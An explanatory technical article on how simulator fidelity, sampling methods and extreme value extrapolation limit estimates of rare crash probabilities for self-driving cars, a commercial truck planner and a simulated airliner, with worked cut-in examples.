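# How simulator fidelity limits rare-event probability estimates for autonomous systems

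## What is being estimated, and why is simulation needed?

Self-driving cars, aircraft autopilots, robots and software agents act without a person approving each step, and the people who build, insure and regulate them want to know how often they will fail dangerously. For a mature system the rate is very low, perhaps one crash in a hundred million kilometres. Nobody can measure a rate that low by waiting for crashes before the system goes into service. Engineers therefore estimate it by running the system, or a copy of its software, through many simulated situations and calculating how probable failure is in them.

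Simulation estimates the probability of a crash in the simulator. That estimate holds for real roads only to the extent that the simulator matches them in the conditions that lead to crashes, and engineers have little real data about those conditions because they are rare.

### A car and a cut-in

A self-driving car is travelling along a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when another vehicle, travelling at 22 metres per second, moves into its lane a short distance ahead (a cut-in), and the car must brake. The car, with its sensors, software and brakes, is the *system under test*. The gap, the other driver's speed, the grip of the road and the light differ from one cut-in to the next. X denotes one complete set of such conditions, and the *operating distribution*, P₀, is the probability distribution of X in real use.

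A *performance measure*, f(X), is a number computed from each run that says how close the run came to failure. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, used the lowest time-to-collision in the run, where time-to-collision is roughly the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. Suppose the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at a constant rate a. The closing speed is 8 metres per second, so the car uses up 8 × 0.5 + 8²/(2a) metres of gap before the two speeds match. Three illustrative runs:

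| Gap at cut-in | Braking the road allows | Gap needed | Lowest time-to-collision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 6 m/s² (dry) | 9.3 m | 2.0 s | safe |
| 15 m | 3 m/s² (wet) | 14.7 m | 0.5 s | near miss |
| 12 m | 3 m/s² (wet) | 14.7 m | 0 s | collision |

*Failure* means that f(X) reaches or crosses a fixed threshold γ, here zero seconds, which is contact. A *near miss* comes close to the threshold without crossing it. The quantity wanted is

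p = P(f(X) ≤ γ), with X drawn from P₀.

The probability p is the share of the operating distribution that ends in failure. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines the same quantity as the probability of failure per scenario. It multiplies the failure probability within each kind of scenario by how often that kind occurs, then adds the results. The cut-in scenario contributes one term to the sum for the whole car.

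A value of p means little without its unit and the threshold for failure. A probability of 10⁻⁸ per cut-in means one collision in 100 million km if cut-ins happen about once per kilometre, but one in a billion km if they happen once every ten kilometres. Zhao and colleagues let "failure" mean a crash, a death, a near miss or a human taking the wheel, depending on what the assessor cares about.

O'Kelly and colleagues argue that nobody can write down what it means for a car to behave correctly, which is a reason to estimate a probability rather than try to prove that the car always does so. Other drivers can force a crash on any car, and a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it has broken a rule but may have done the right thing.

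### Counting failures on the road

The obvious way to learn p is to drive and count. Suppose the car goes through n independent trials, each with failure probability p, and never fails. Such a clean record has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, so it solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound comes out at

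p ≤ 3/n.

Drug regulators apply the same rule to side effects that no patient in a trial showed. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that a drug is not necessarily harmless just because a trial found no side effects. If each kilometre counts as one statistical trial, supporting a claim of at most one failure per 100 million km requires about 300 million km without a failure.

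*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, applies this arithmetic to the 2013 American road-death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The result is 275 million failure-free miles, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. A test with no failures requires the fewest miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at that rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same fleet.

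Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has since reported 271.3 million miles (about 437 million km) without a human driver through June 2026. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) cites federal estimates that put the American death rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the 3/n rule requires roughly 294 million miles without a death. Waymo's total is close to that distance, which looked out of reach in 2016.

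The record still does not settle the matter, partly because it may include a failure. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another vehicle. Whether this counts as a robotaxi failure depends on the definition chosen beforehand. If it does, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

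The rule also assumes that p is the same in every trial, and Zhao and colleagues point out that software updates and changing surroundings can break that assumption. According to Clubic, Waymo added 50 million miles in its latest quarter. At that pace, 294 million miles would take about eighteen months, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout. This evidence also becomes available only after the cars are carrying passengers, which is late for deciding whether to allow them to.

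Prior knowledge can reduce the number of test miles needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao et al., 2020) uses a Bayesian method, which starts from a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the miles driven. In one example, this method needs 69 million fatality-free miles where the RAND calculation needs 275 million. The prior belief substitutes for the missing miles, so it needs justification. Zhao and colleagues call the choice of suitable priors for autonomous vehicles an open problem.

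### Counting failures in a simulator

Simulation replaces kilometres with runs. In the plainest method, called Monte Carlo, the computer draws n sets of conditions from the operating distribution, simulates each, and reports the fraction that fail:

p̂ = (number of runs with f(Xᵢ) ≤ γ) / n.

The standard deviation of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error, which for small p is about

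1/√(np).

The product np is the number of failures one expects to see, so the accuracy depends on how many failures turn up, however many uneventful runs surround them. A relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures. At p = 10⁻⁸ that means 10¹⁰ runs. (Kalra and Paddock's 96 deaths come from the same formula: a 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a standard error of 10% gives a precision of 20%.)

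If each simulated cut-in lasts twenty seconds, 10¹⁰ runs amount to some 6,300 years of traffic. The simulator that O'Kelly and colleagues built ran up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor, so a thousand processors at that top speed would need about eleven weeks. A rich company could do this once, but repeating it after each software change would be impractical, and a failure ten times rarer would take ten times as long. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed by drawing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting the estimate accordingly.

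The statistical problem is as hard in a simulator as on the road, but simulated trials cost less, can run in parallel before release, and put nobody at risk. Engineers can also choose the test conditions, which they can't do on a public road.

### What a simulator contains

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving, and divides a driving test into six parts: scenario, actors, perception, localization, actuation and control hardware. In the cut-in, these six parts form a loop.

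The scenario fixes the road and the weather. The actor model determines when the other driver changes lanes and how hard they brake afterwards. A perception model turns the scene into the camera images or radar returns that the car's software receives, while localization estimates the car's own position and motion. The driving software, running on the car's real electronic control unit or on an ordinary computer, calculates a braking command. The actuation model (brakes, tyres and vehicle dynamics) converts that command into deceleration. The simulation then advances by a fraction of a second and the loop repeats, so an error in one part changes what all the others receive next.

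Engineers can replace almost any of these parts with a real component. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, a physical control unit reacts to simulated inputs, and in vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a physical car brakes for a simulated vehicle. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore classify each part separately, since a single experiment can combine real brakes with simulated traffic.

The simulator also needs an operating distribution, which has to be built too. O'Kelly and colleagues trained a set of neural networks on video of American motorway traffic to imitate the drivers in it. They say that the failure probability is meaningful only to the extent that this distribution can be estimated, and acknowledge that recordings of human traffic do not show how people behave around an autonomous car. For example, some drivers might cut in more tightly because they trust the car to brake, and the recordings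 would not include this behaviour.

Lambertenghi and colleagues define *fidelity* as how accurately a model represents selected properties of the thing it models, and use *realism* more broadly for resemblance to real observations, scenarios or behaviour. How lifelike a simulator looks is a poor guide to its fidelity. A simulator that renders rain in detail can still give the tyres too much grip on a wet road. For testing a car that senses the gap by radar, a simulator that draws traffic as grey boxes but gets the stopping distance right to a few centimetres may be more useful. The description "high fidelity" is therefore incomplete unless it states which properties were checked, and over what range. Lambertenghi and colleagues compare a camera recording with a similar simulated scene and mark four visible differences, including the road markings and the shape of the vehicles. They note that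 whether these differences affect the driving or the test result needs separate investigation.

### Two probabilities and three errors

A car has two failure probabilities. The *simulated failure probability*, p_sim, is the probability of failure in the simulator under the simulator's operating distribution. The *real failure probability*, p_real, is the probability of the same failure in real use. Simulation lets us estimate p_sim, but p_real is what matters to a passenger.

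An estimate p̂ can miss p_real in three ways. To separate them, suppose that the runs contained no collisions at all and the analyst fitted a curve to the near misses and extended it to the threshold. Let p_fit be the value this procedure would settle on if it had unlimited runs of the same kind. Then

p̂ − p_real = (p̂ − p_fit) + (p_fit − p_sim) + (p_sim − p_real).

The first bracketed term is *sampling error*, which comes from the random choice of runs. It shrinks as the number of runs n grows, in proportion to 1/√n for plain Monte Carlo.

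The second is *extrapolation error*. It is zero if the analyst counts simulated failures directly, because p_fit and p_sim are then the same number. Otherwise, it depends on whether the curve keeps its shape between the mildest events used in the fit and failure. More runs may help by producing near misses closer to the threshold, but this isn't guaranteed. For example, braking that works smoothly down to a half-second margin may stop working below that.

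The third bracket is *fidelity error*, which more runs cannot reduce. Zhao and colleagues make the same separation when they compare an estimate from simulation with one from road tests. They attribute the difference to sampling variation in both estimates and a simulator bias that only a better simulator can reduce. Suppose the simulator overstates wet-road grip, so that p_sim is 10⁻⁸ while p_real is 10⁻⁷. Ten billion runs estimate p_sim with a relative error of 10%, and a trillion runs reduce that error to 1%, but the estimate is still about ten times smaller than p_real.

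The direction of the fidelity error matters as much as its size. A simulator that is less demanding than real roads produces what Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence, because real failures do not show up in it. Some of these failures are masked events, which the simulator prevents from appearing or being recorded. A simulator that is more demanding than real roads produces false alarms, and engineers look for defects the car does not have. Zhao and colleagues regard false alarms as possibly tolerable and missed hazards as catastrophic. The same simulator can overstate collisions in fog and understate them on wet roads, and the two errors can cancel in the total. Zhao and colleagues therefore warn that simulated and real estimates may agree closely even when the failures behind them are very different.

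## How do sampling methods reach rare failures inside a simulator?

Importance sampling and splitting steer the simulator towards failure and then correct the estimate for the steering, which avoids most of the uneventful runs that plain Monte Carlo needs. The simulator still has to produce the collision, so these methods have no extrapolation error, unlike extreme value theory, which extends a curve fitted to milder events.

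### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the conditions X from a substitute distribution Q, the *proposal*, in which failures are common. Each failure then counts according to its weight,

w(X) = P₀(X) / Q(X),

which compares how often the operating distribution produces those conditions with how often the proposal does. The estimate is the weighted share of failures:

p̂ = (1/n) × (sum of w(Xᵢ) over the runs with f(Xᵢ) ≤ γ).

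This estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, as long as Q can produce every failure that P₀ can (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*).

Suppose the car in the cut-in example collides only when a slippery road coincides with a gap too short to brake in, and that one cut-in in 100 million has this combination. An engineer who suspects this deliberately draws the combination in one run out of ten and draws the other nine from the operating distribution. Each collision then has a weight of 10⁻⁸/0.1 = 10⁻⁷. About 100 of 1,000 runs end in a collision, so the estimate is 100 × 10⁻⁷/1,000 = 10⁻⁸. Its relative error is just under 10%, and plain Monte Carlo needs ten billion runs to match that.

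This engineer knew where to look for failures, but nobody knows that for a real driving system, so an algorithm has to learn the proposal. The ideal proposal is the operating distribution restricted to failures, but constructing it exactly requires already knowing p. The *cross-entropy method* approximates it in rounds. Each round simulates a batch of runs, selects the most dangerous few per cent, and shifts the proposal to make conditions like those in the selected runs more likely.

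O'Kelly and colleagues applied this method in 2018 to six vehicles on a 2 km stretch of motorway in California. About 500 numbers described each run, including the starting positions and speeds and 404 weights of the neural network that drove the other vehicles. Under the learned proposal, the other vehicles boxed in the tested car, and those behind it were 20% faster. Sampling from this proposal produced dangerous events 2 to 20 times as often as plain Monte Carlo.

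That gain is much smaller than the ten-million-fold saving in the invented example. The weights become numerically unstable in hundreds of dimensions, so O'Kelly and colleagues limited how far the proposal could move. With 100,000 runs from the learned proposal, they estimated the probability of a time-to-collision below 0.14 seconds as 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, with a standard error of 45%, compared with 71% for 100,000 ordinary runs. This comparison excludes the 500,000 runs used to learn the proposal.

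### Splitting and subset simulation

Splitting breaks one very improbable event into a chain of fairly probable ones. The analyst sets intermediate levels L₁ > L₂ > … > γ on the performance measure, and writes

p = P(f ≤ L₁) × P(f ≤ L₂ | f ≤ L₁) × … × P(f ≤ γ | f ≤ L_{K−1}).

If each of eight factors is 0.1, the product is 10⁻⁸. *Multilevel splitting* and *subset simulation* are closely related versions of this idea.

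For the cut-in, the computer first simulates 1,000 ordinary cases and sets L₁ at the time-to-collision that separates the worst 100 from the rest. It copies those 100, changes their conditions slightly (a metre less gap, a little less grip), and keeps a change only if the new run still falls below L₁. A further acceptance rule keeps the conditions in the same proportions as in the operating distribution. Once it has 1,000 such runs, it sets L₂ the same way, and repeats the process until the worst 100 are all collisions.

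If the runs at each level were independent, these 8,000 runs would estimate 10⁻⁸ with a relative error of about 27%. Plain Monte Carlo would need 1.4 billion runs for the same precision. In practice each copy resembles the run it was copied from, so 1,000 runs carry less information than 1,000 independent ones and the error is larger.

Plain counting uses the performance measure f only to decide whether a run failed. Splitting also uses it to rank the safe runs and discards the nine-tenths that look safest, so a poor ranking throws away the runs that were closest to becoming collisions. Learned proposals also depend on how f ranks runs. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time-to-collision from the centre of the car, which gave sideswipes lower values than head-on or rear-end crashes, so many of the runs they ranked as most dangerous were sideswipes. Measuring from the bumper would have directed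 the search toward different runs.

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaces the hard levels of splitting with a penalty that rises gradually. The method chooses the next runs using the gradient of f, the direction in which conditions become more dangerous fastest. It also trains neural networks to reshape the space of conditions so that successive stages overlap more. For a simulated rocket that missed its landing pad with probability 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, the method's typical error was about 10%, compared with 18% for splitting and 105% for plain Monte Carlo with the same number of runs.

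Splitting did worse than plain Monte Carlo in a task where a small car has to climb out of a valley. The failures formed a thin, sharply curved region that was hard to explore through small changes to the conditions. The typical error was 74% for splitting, 49% for plain Monte Carlo and 31% for neural bridge sampling.

### A commercial truck

Researchers developed these methods largely on simple driving software. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied two related search methods to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and the truck received a slightly wrong position for that vehicle at each time step. The methods searched for sequences of these errors that would cause a collision.

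Two thousand plain Monte Carlo runs of a commercial planner produced no collision. The Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following formula that earlier studies often used as the system under test, crashed in 40% of its Monte Carlo runs. Because the formula evidently fails much more easily, a method that finds its failures may not find those of a commercial planner.

*Adaptive stress testing* trains a reinforcement-learning agent to choose the position errors, rewarding it for collisions and for likely errors. It caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. *Diffusion-based failure sampling* repeatedly trains a generative model on the least safe 30% of its own runs. It caused nine collisions in 300 runs, but these were more varied than those from adaptive stress testing and involved far more probable errors. In four of the nine, the truck could not have stopped even with full braking. Warner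 and colleagues count the other five as failures of the planner.

None of these percentages is a failure probability. The 94.6% measures how well the agent learned to cause crashes, and turning it into an estimate of p_sim would require weighting every collision. Warner and colleagues report no such estimate. Their model of the position errors is also an assumed upper limit that a sensor should meet, not a measurement of the truck's sensors. The study's evidence on frequency is its 2,000 clean runs, which by the 3/n rule put p_sim below about 0.15% per cut-in under those assumed errors. The nine varied collisions are probably more useful than that bound to engineers who want to repair the planner.

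### Failures that the sampler never finds

Warner and colleagues found that adaptive stress testing was prone to *mode collapse*, in which it kept reproducing one pattern of failure. This is a nuisance for debugging, but in a probability estimate it can cause a large error that the usual statistics do not reveal.

Suppose the car in the cut-in example can also crash in a way the engineer did not suspect. In low sun its camera loses a vehicle 40 metres ahead, and the car never brakes. If this happens with probability 3 × 10⁻⁸, p_sim is 4 × 10⁻⁸. Nine-tenths of the engineer's runs come from the operating distribution and could include this glare collision, but the chance that it appears in 1,000 runs is about one in 37,000. The engineer will almost certainly report 10⁻⁸ with a relative error of 10%, when the correct value is four times as large. The glare collision is an *undiscovered event*,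 meaning one that the simulator can produce but that has not appeared in the runs so far.

The estimator is still unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible experiments is correct, but nearly every individual experiment gives an estimate that is too low. In the one experiment in 37,000 that includes a glare collision, the collision run has a weight of about 1.1 and raises the estimate to roughly 10⁻³.

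*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that importance sampling can underestimate a failure probability while reporting a small error. In its example, X follows a standard normal distribution and failure lies in both tails, but the samples come from a proposal distribution centred on only one of them. If failure means X above 5 or below −4.5, a proposal centred on 5 practically never reaches the lower tail, so the estimate settles near 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The true probability is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, about 13 times higher, but the reported relative error with 10,000 runs would be about 2%.

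Learned proposals have the same problem. Delecki and colleagues tested a pendulum that was about equally likely to fall to the left or right. Their cross-entropy sampler pushed it in only one direction, and its estimates averaged 54% below the true value. The estimates varied by only about five percentage points across ten repetitions, so repeating the experiment would have falsely reassured an analyst. In a two-dimensional test by Arief and colleagues, a simple cross-entropy sampler underestimated the probability by about 50%, although its estimated relative error was mostly under 5%. Splitting underestimated it by 30–40%.

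Better samplers reduce the problem. Delecki and colleagues proposed one that chooses each disturbance based on the system's current state. In a pendulum simulation, it found both ways the pendulum can fall, and its failure probability estimates were within about 4% of the true value on average. They could check this because the pendulum fails about twice in 100,000 runs, so ten million ordinary runs were enough to provide a reference value. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁸, the same check would take billions of ordinary runs.

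Splitting would have trouble with the glare collision too. A cut-in at 40 metres with a working camera is one of the safest runs by time-to-collision, so the first level discards it. The ranking doesn't show that a small change in the sun's angle would turn it into a crash.

### Certificates

One protection is to keep part of the proposal ordinary. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a share α of the runs from the region they suspect and the rest from the operating distribution, as the engineer did with α = 0.1. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), and this cap lets them prove an upper bound for a finite number of runs. With confidence 1 − β,

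p_sim ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + [7 ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1))] × 1/(1 − α),

where V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes (zero for a safe run, the weight for a failure).

The bound holds even if the sampler has missed some kinds of failure, but this guarantee requires the last term. For the engineer's 1,000 runs at 95% confidence, that term is about 0.0096, so the engineer can certify only that the car crashes in fewer than one in a hundred cut-ins, which is far too weak to support a claim of 10⁻⁸. The term shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, so reducing it to 10⁻⁸ takes about a billion runs, whereas plain Monte Carlo needs 300 million failure-free runs to support the same bound by the 3/n rule. At probabilities this small, allowing for any undiscovered event eliminates the savings in runs that importance sampling was meant to provide.

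The method can still help with less extreme claims. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a car braking behind another. They chose starting conditions that would be safe if the car could brake at 8 m/s², then simulated a car that could brake at only 3 m/s². Their bound approached the true failure probability faster than a standard bound based on counting failures.

Arief and colleagues' method, Deep-PrAE, obtains much smaller bounds by assuming that making conditions more extreme never moves a run out of the failure region. If a cut-in with a 12-metre gap on a wet road ends in a collision, then every cut-in with a shorter gap and less grip must also end in one. Every run milder than a safe run must therefore be safe too.

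Deep-PrAE first simulates a sample of conditions and marks as safe every condition milder than one that ran safely. It treats all other conditions, including untested ones, as failures, so this failure region contains every real failure in the simulator. A neural network simplifies the region's boundary while keeping it conservative. The method then finds the most likely point in each part of the failure region and builds a proposal that covers all of these points, which prevents it from sampling only one tail. The result is an upper bound on p_sim, which was at most 2.5 times the true value in one test on a random walk.

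Arief and colleagues say that 1,000 runs of a simulated car-following test, taking under seven minutes, would be enough to check whether the crash probability is below 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.7 months for plain Monte Carlo. The saving depends on the assumption about extremes, which they examined in this test by plotting five of the fifteen random inputs in pairs. The assumption is plausible for a car that follows a simple braking formula, but much less so for one that uses a camera and a neural network, which might recognise a vehicle at 15 metres and miss the same vehicle at 40. The glare collision breaks the assumption, so the bound could be too low. The proof also requires a known operating distribution in which extreme conditions become improbable quickly enough.

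All of these guarantees concern p_sim. Sinha and colleagues prove that their method's error shrinks as the number of runs grows, as long as the chains of modified runs explore the space thoroughly. But they take the operating distribution as given, and warn that a mismatch with reality could lead to overconfidence. One of their experiments shows how narrow a guarantee can be. Other researchers had formally proved that a controller for the car in the valley would succeed from every starting position in a certain range if the car started at rest. When Sinha and colleagues added a very small random starting speed, the controller failed about 16 times in a million.

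A sampler is likewise limited to the conditions its simulator can produce. If the software that renders the camera images leaves out glare from a low sun, the sampler can't propose scenes with glare, and reweighting the samples can't correct for their absence. With more runs, the estimate converges on the car's failure probability when there is no glare.

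## How is a failure probability extrapolated from milder simulated events?

When the simulation budget runs out before any collision occurs, counting failures gives an estimated probability of zero. If the analyst also cannot steer the simulator towards a collision, they can extrapolate from events that did occur. One method is to fit a curve to near misses from ordinary runs and extend it to the failure threshold. Another is to make the conditions artificially severe, count the failures, and follow the trend back to ordinary conditions. Both methods add extrapolation error to the estimate.

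### Peaks over threshold

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the rarest and largest values in a record. Civil engineers first used it to judge what forces a structure must withstand, and it can estimate how often the sea will overtop a wall that no recorded flood has reached. The *peaks-over-threshold* method applies the same idea to near misses. Bai, Lam and Engelke (2022), in *Rare-Event Simulation Without Variance Reduction*, set it out for simulation in four steps, which for the cut-in look like this:

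1. Simulate n cut-ins drawn from the operating distribution and record the lowest time-to-collision in each.
2. Choose a cut-off u, say 2 seconds, and keep only the runs that fall below it. Their share of all runs is z.
3. Calculate how far below u each of these runs went (its depth), and fit a *generalized Pareto distribution* to the depths.
4. Read off the probability of a depth that reaches contact.

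The last step uses the formula

P = z (1 + ky/s)^(−1/k),

where y is the distance from u to failure, here 2 seconds. The scale s is roughly the average depth of the near misses, and the shape k determines how quickly deeper ones become rarer. When k is zero, the formula becomes z × e^(−y/s), and every further s of depth divides the probability by the same factor. A positive k gives a heavier tail, in which deep near misses are more common. A negative k gives a tail that stops: no run can go deeper than s/|k|, and anything beyond that has probability zero.

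Analysts use this curve because of a theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan. For a wide class of distributions, including the normal, exponential and uniform, the depths follow a generalized Pareto distribution more closely as u approaches the most extreme possible value. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that analysts cannot verify in practice that a simulator's output belongs to this class. The theorem also describes a limit, so it does not guarantee a good fit at any particular cut-off.

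The cut-off u must be severe enough that the curve describes the tail instead of fairly ordinary cut-ins, but mild enough to keep enough runs for a stable fit. *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022) describes the usual practice of refitting the curve at many cut-offs and looking for a range over which k stays constant. Åsljung adds that finding a suitable cut-off is difficult and often relies on experience.

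An older method, *block maxima*, needs no cut-off. The analyst divides the record into equal blocks, such as hours of driving, keeps the worst value from each, and fits a related curve called the generalized extreme value distribution. This discards data when several bad events fall in the same block. The blocks must also be comparable, so rush hour and night cannot be mixed freely. Åsljung prefers peaks over threshold because it uses more of the data, while *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) uses block maxima because peaks over threshold is very sensitive to the cut-off.

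### A worked example

Suppose an analyst simulates 100,000 cut-ins and none ends in a collision. In 1,000 of them the lowest time-to-collision is under 2 seconds, so z = 0.01. The fitted scale is 0.2 seconds, which puts contact ten times that distance beyond the cut-off (y/s = 10). The estimate now depends on the shape:

| Shape k | Near misses expected below 1 second, out of 1,000 | Estimated collision probability |
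|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0 | 7 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| −0.05 | 3 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| −0.1 | 1 | 0 |

Changing the shape k from 0 to −0.05 changes the predicted number of runs below 1 second by only a few, but it changes the collision probability by a factor of nearly 50. The two shapes cannot be reliably distinguished from the data, because the standard error of a fitted k near zero is about 1/√m, where m is the number of near misses. With 1,000 near misses, the standard error is about 0.03.

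With the error in s also included, the 95% interval around 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ extends by a factor of about 13 in each direction. A million runs, with 10,000 near misses, would narrow this to a factor of a little over two. That would improve on counting collisions directly, since at this probability a million runs have only about a one-in-three chance of producing any. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in s and k, not the possibility that the curve changes form before contact.

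The zero in the last row is the most misleading result. With k = −0.1, the tail stops at a depth of 0.2/0.1 = 2 seconds, which is the point of contact, so the estimated probability of a collision is zero. Yet by the 3/n rule, 100,000 runs without a collision support only an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁵. The zero comes from the fitted curve, and a slightly different k would have removed it.

### How far a fitted curve reaches

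Bai and colleagues tested the method on problems with known answers. In one, each run produced the average of ten normally distributed numbers, and failure meant an average of 1.5 or more, which has a probability of 1.05 × 10⁻⁶. They made a million runs, fitted the curve to the most extreme 0.1% of the results, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. The estimates averaged 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, and half of them lay between 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. Counting failures in the same runs gave an estimate of zero more than 30% of the time, and would have needed almost three times as many runs to be as precise.

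The choice of cut-off affected the estimates even in this simple problem. When Bai and colleagues fitted the curve to the most extreme 1% of runs, the estimates averaged 44% below the true value. When they used the most extreme 0.01%, which left only 100 runs, the average was about right, but the estimates varied more and were occasionally zero.

Moving the failure threshold from 1.5 to 2 lowered the true probability to 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁰ and roughly doubled the distance from the 0.1% cut-off to failure. At this distance, the method became unreliable. The median estimate was 1.7 × 10⁻¹², about 70 times too low. A quarter of the experiments gave estimates below 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, but a few gave estimates so large that the average was more than four times too high. An analyst who runs the experiment once cannot tell whether the estimate is too low or too high.

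A million runs should contain about one event with a probability of 10⁻⁶, so the successful test barely extended the curve past the data. The failed test extended it to an event about 8,000 times rarer. By that standard, using 100,000 runs to support a claim of 10⁻⁸ is ambitious, because the event is a thousand times rarer than the rarest event expected in those runs.

The method did better on problems with heavy tails. In the most favourable one, counting would have needed 25 times as many runs for the same precision. The method also worked on a neural network that reads handwritten digits. Random noise in the image changed the network's answer about 1.1 times in a million, and the estimates averaged 1.03 in a million. But an importance sampler was far more accurate where Bai and colleagues could design one by hand. In the normal problem, the sampler's estimates varied by less than 0.3%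 at both failure thresholds. They recommend the fitted curve when no efficient sampler is available, as a supplement to counting that needs almost no extra computation once the runs exist.

### Enlarging the inputs

The other kind of extrapolation does not need near misses. The analyst converts the random inputs to standard normal variables and multiplies their spread by a factor c, so that very short gaps and very slippery roads become common and collisions appear in an affordable number of runs. For each of several values of c, the analyst converts the share of runs that fail, p, into a *reliability index*,

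b = Φ⁻¹(1 − p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The index is the number of standard deviations beyond which a normal variable falls with probability p. It is about 3.1 for one in a thousand and 5.6 for 10⁻⁸. The analyst fits a curve to the indices and extends it back to c = 1, the real spread.

In the simplest case, a collision happens when a weighted sum of the inputs passes a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 5.6 standard deviations from the mean, so that the collision probability is 10⁻⁸. Multiplying the spread of the inputs by 2.5 puts the limit only 5.6/2.5 = 2.24 standard deviations away. About 1.2% of runs then end in a collision, or about 12 in 1,000. The distance in standard deviations can be estimated from this collision rate, and multiplying it by 2.5 recovers 5.6 and hence 10⁻⁸.

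This method needs far fewer runs, but the multiplication also enlarges the sampling error. A count of 12 has a relative standard error of 29%, and shifting the count by one standard error in either direction gives final estimates of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 4 × 10⁻⁸. If the limit is curved, or if the car can crash in several ways, the index is no longer proportional to 1/c. The analyst then has to use runs under exaggerated conditions to infer how it departs from proportionality.

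Romani de Oliveira and Musiak (2018), in *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Extremely Rare Accidents*, tried this at Boeing on a simulated airliner. The airliner descends between two peaks 3,600 feet high with a faulty altimeter, which makes it fly too high or too low until the pilot notices and climbs. Each flight has four random variables: the altitude error (standard deviation 100 feet), the pilot's reaction time (mean 30 seconds) and two components of wind. With no fault and no wind, the aircraft clears the terrain by 1,354 feet. In still air, it crashes only if it flies about 1,400 feet too low and the pilot takes more than 200 seconds to react.

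Extrapolation gave a reliability index of 13.4 for the real inputs, which Romani de Oliveira and Musiak converted to a crash probability of 1.66 × 10⁻⁴¹. Their own method divides the four-dimensional input space into boxes, makes the boxes smaller where crashes occur, simulates the centre of each, and adds up the probabilities of the boxes that lead to a crash. It gave a probability of 1.66 × 10⁻²¹ for the same event, 10²⁰ times higher, although both methods used about 250,000 simulated flights of the same aircraft with the same input distributions.

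The disagreement looks much smaller on the index scale, where the extrapolation takes place. A probability of 1.66 × 10⁻²¹ corresponds to an index of about 9.5, so the two indices differ by about 40%. An error of that size in a fitted curve would be unremarkable in many fields, but here it changes the estimated probability by twenty orders of magnitude.

Romani de Oliveira and Musiak say they do not understand why the gap exists. They favour their own method because its higher estimate is more cautious in a risk assessment. That is a sensible basis for a decision, but it doesn't show that the higher estimate is closer to the truth. Counting simulated crashes can't determine which estimate is closer either. For a related event with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷, they calculate that plain Monte Carlo would need about a million years of computing to produce one crash.

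The study did not attempt the extrapolation in a second version of the simulation, where thousands of small random gusts of turbulence acted on the aircraft during each flight. Enlarging the gusts would have made the aircraft unstable, and loss of control would have caused most of the resulting crashes. The study concerned an aircraft that flies into a mountain while fully under control, and the frequency of such crashes need not be related to any trend in loss-of-control crashes.

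### Tests on driving data

Driving records let researchers compare an extrapolated crash rate with real crashes. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017), in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, used field data from 250,000 km of human driving. The data contained no collisions, so the 3/n rule would support only an upper bound of one collision per 83,000 km. They instead extrapolated from near misses and got a collision rate that was reasonable compared with crash statistics for rear-end collisions.

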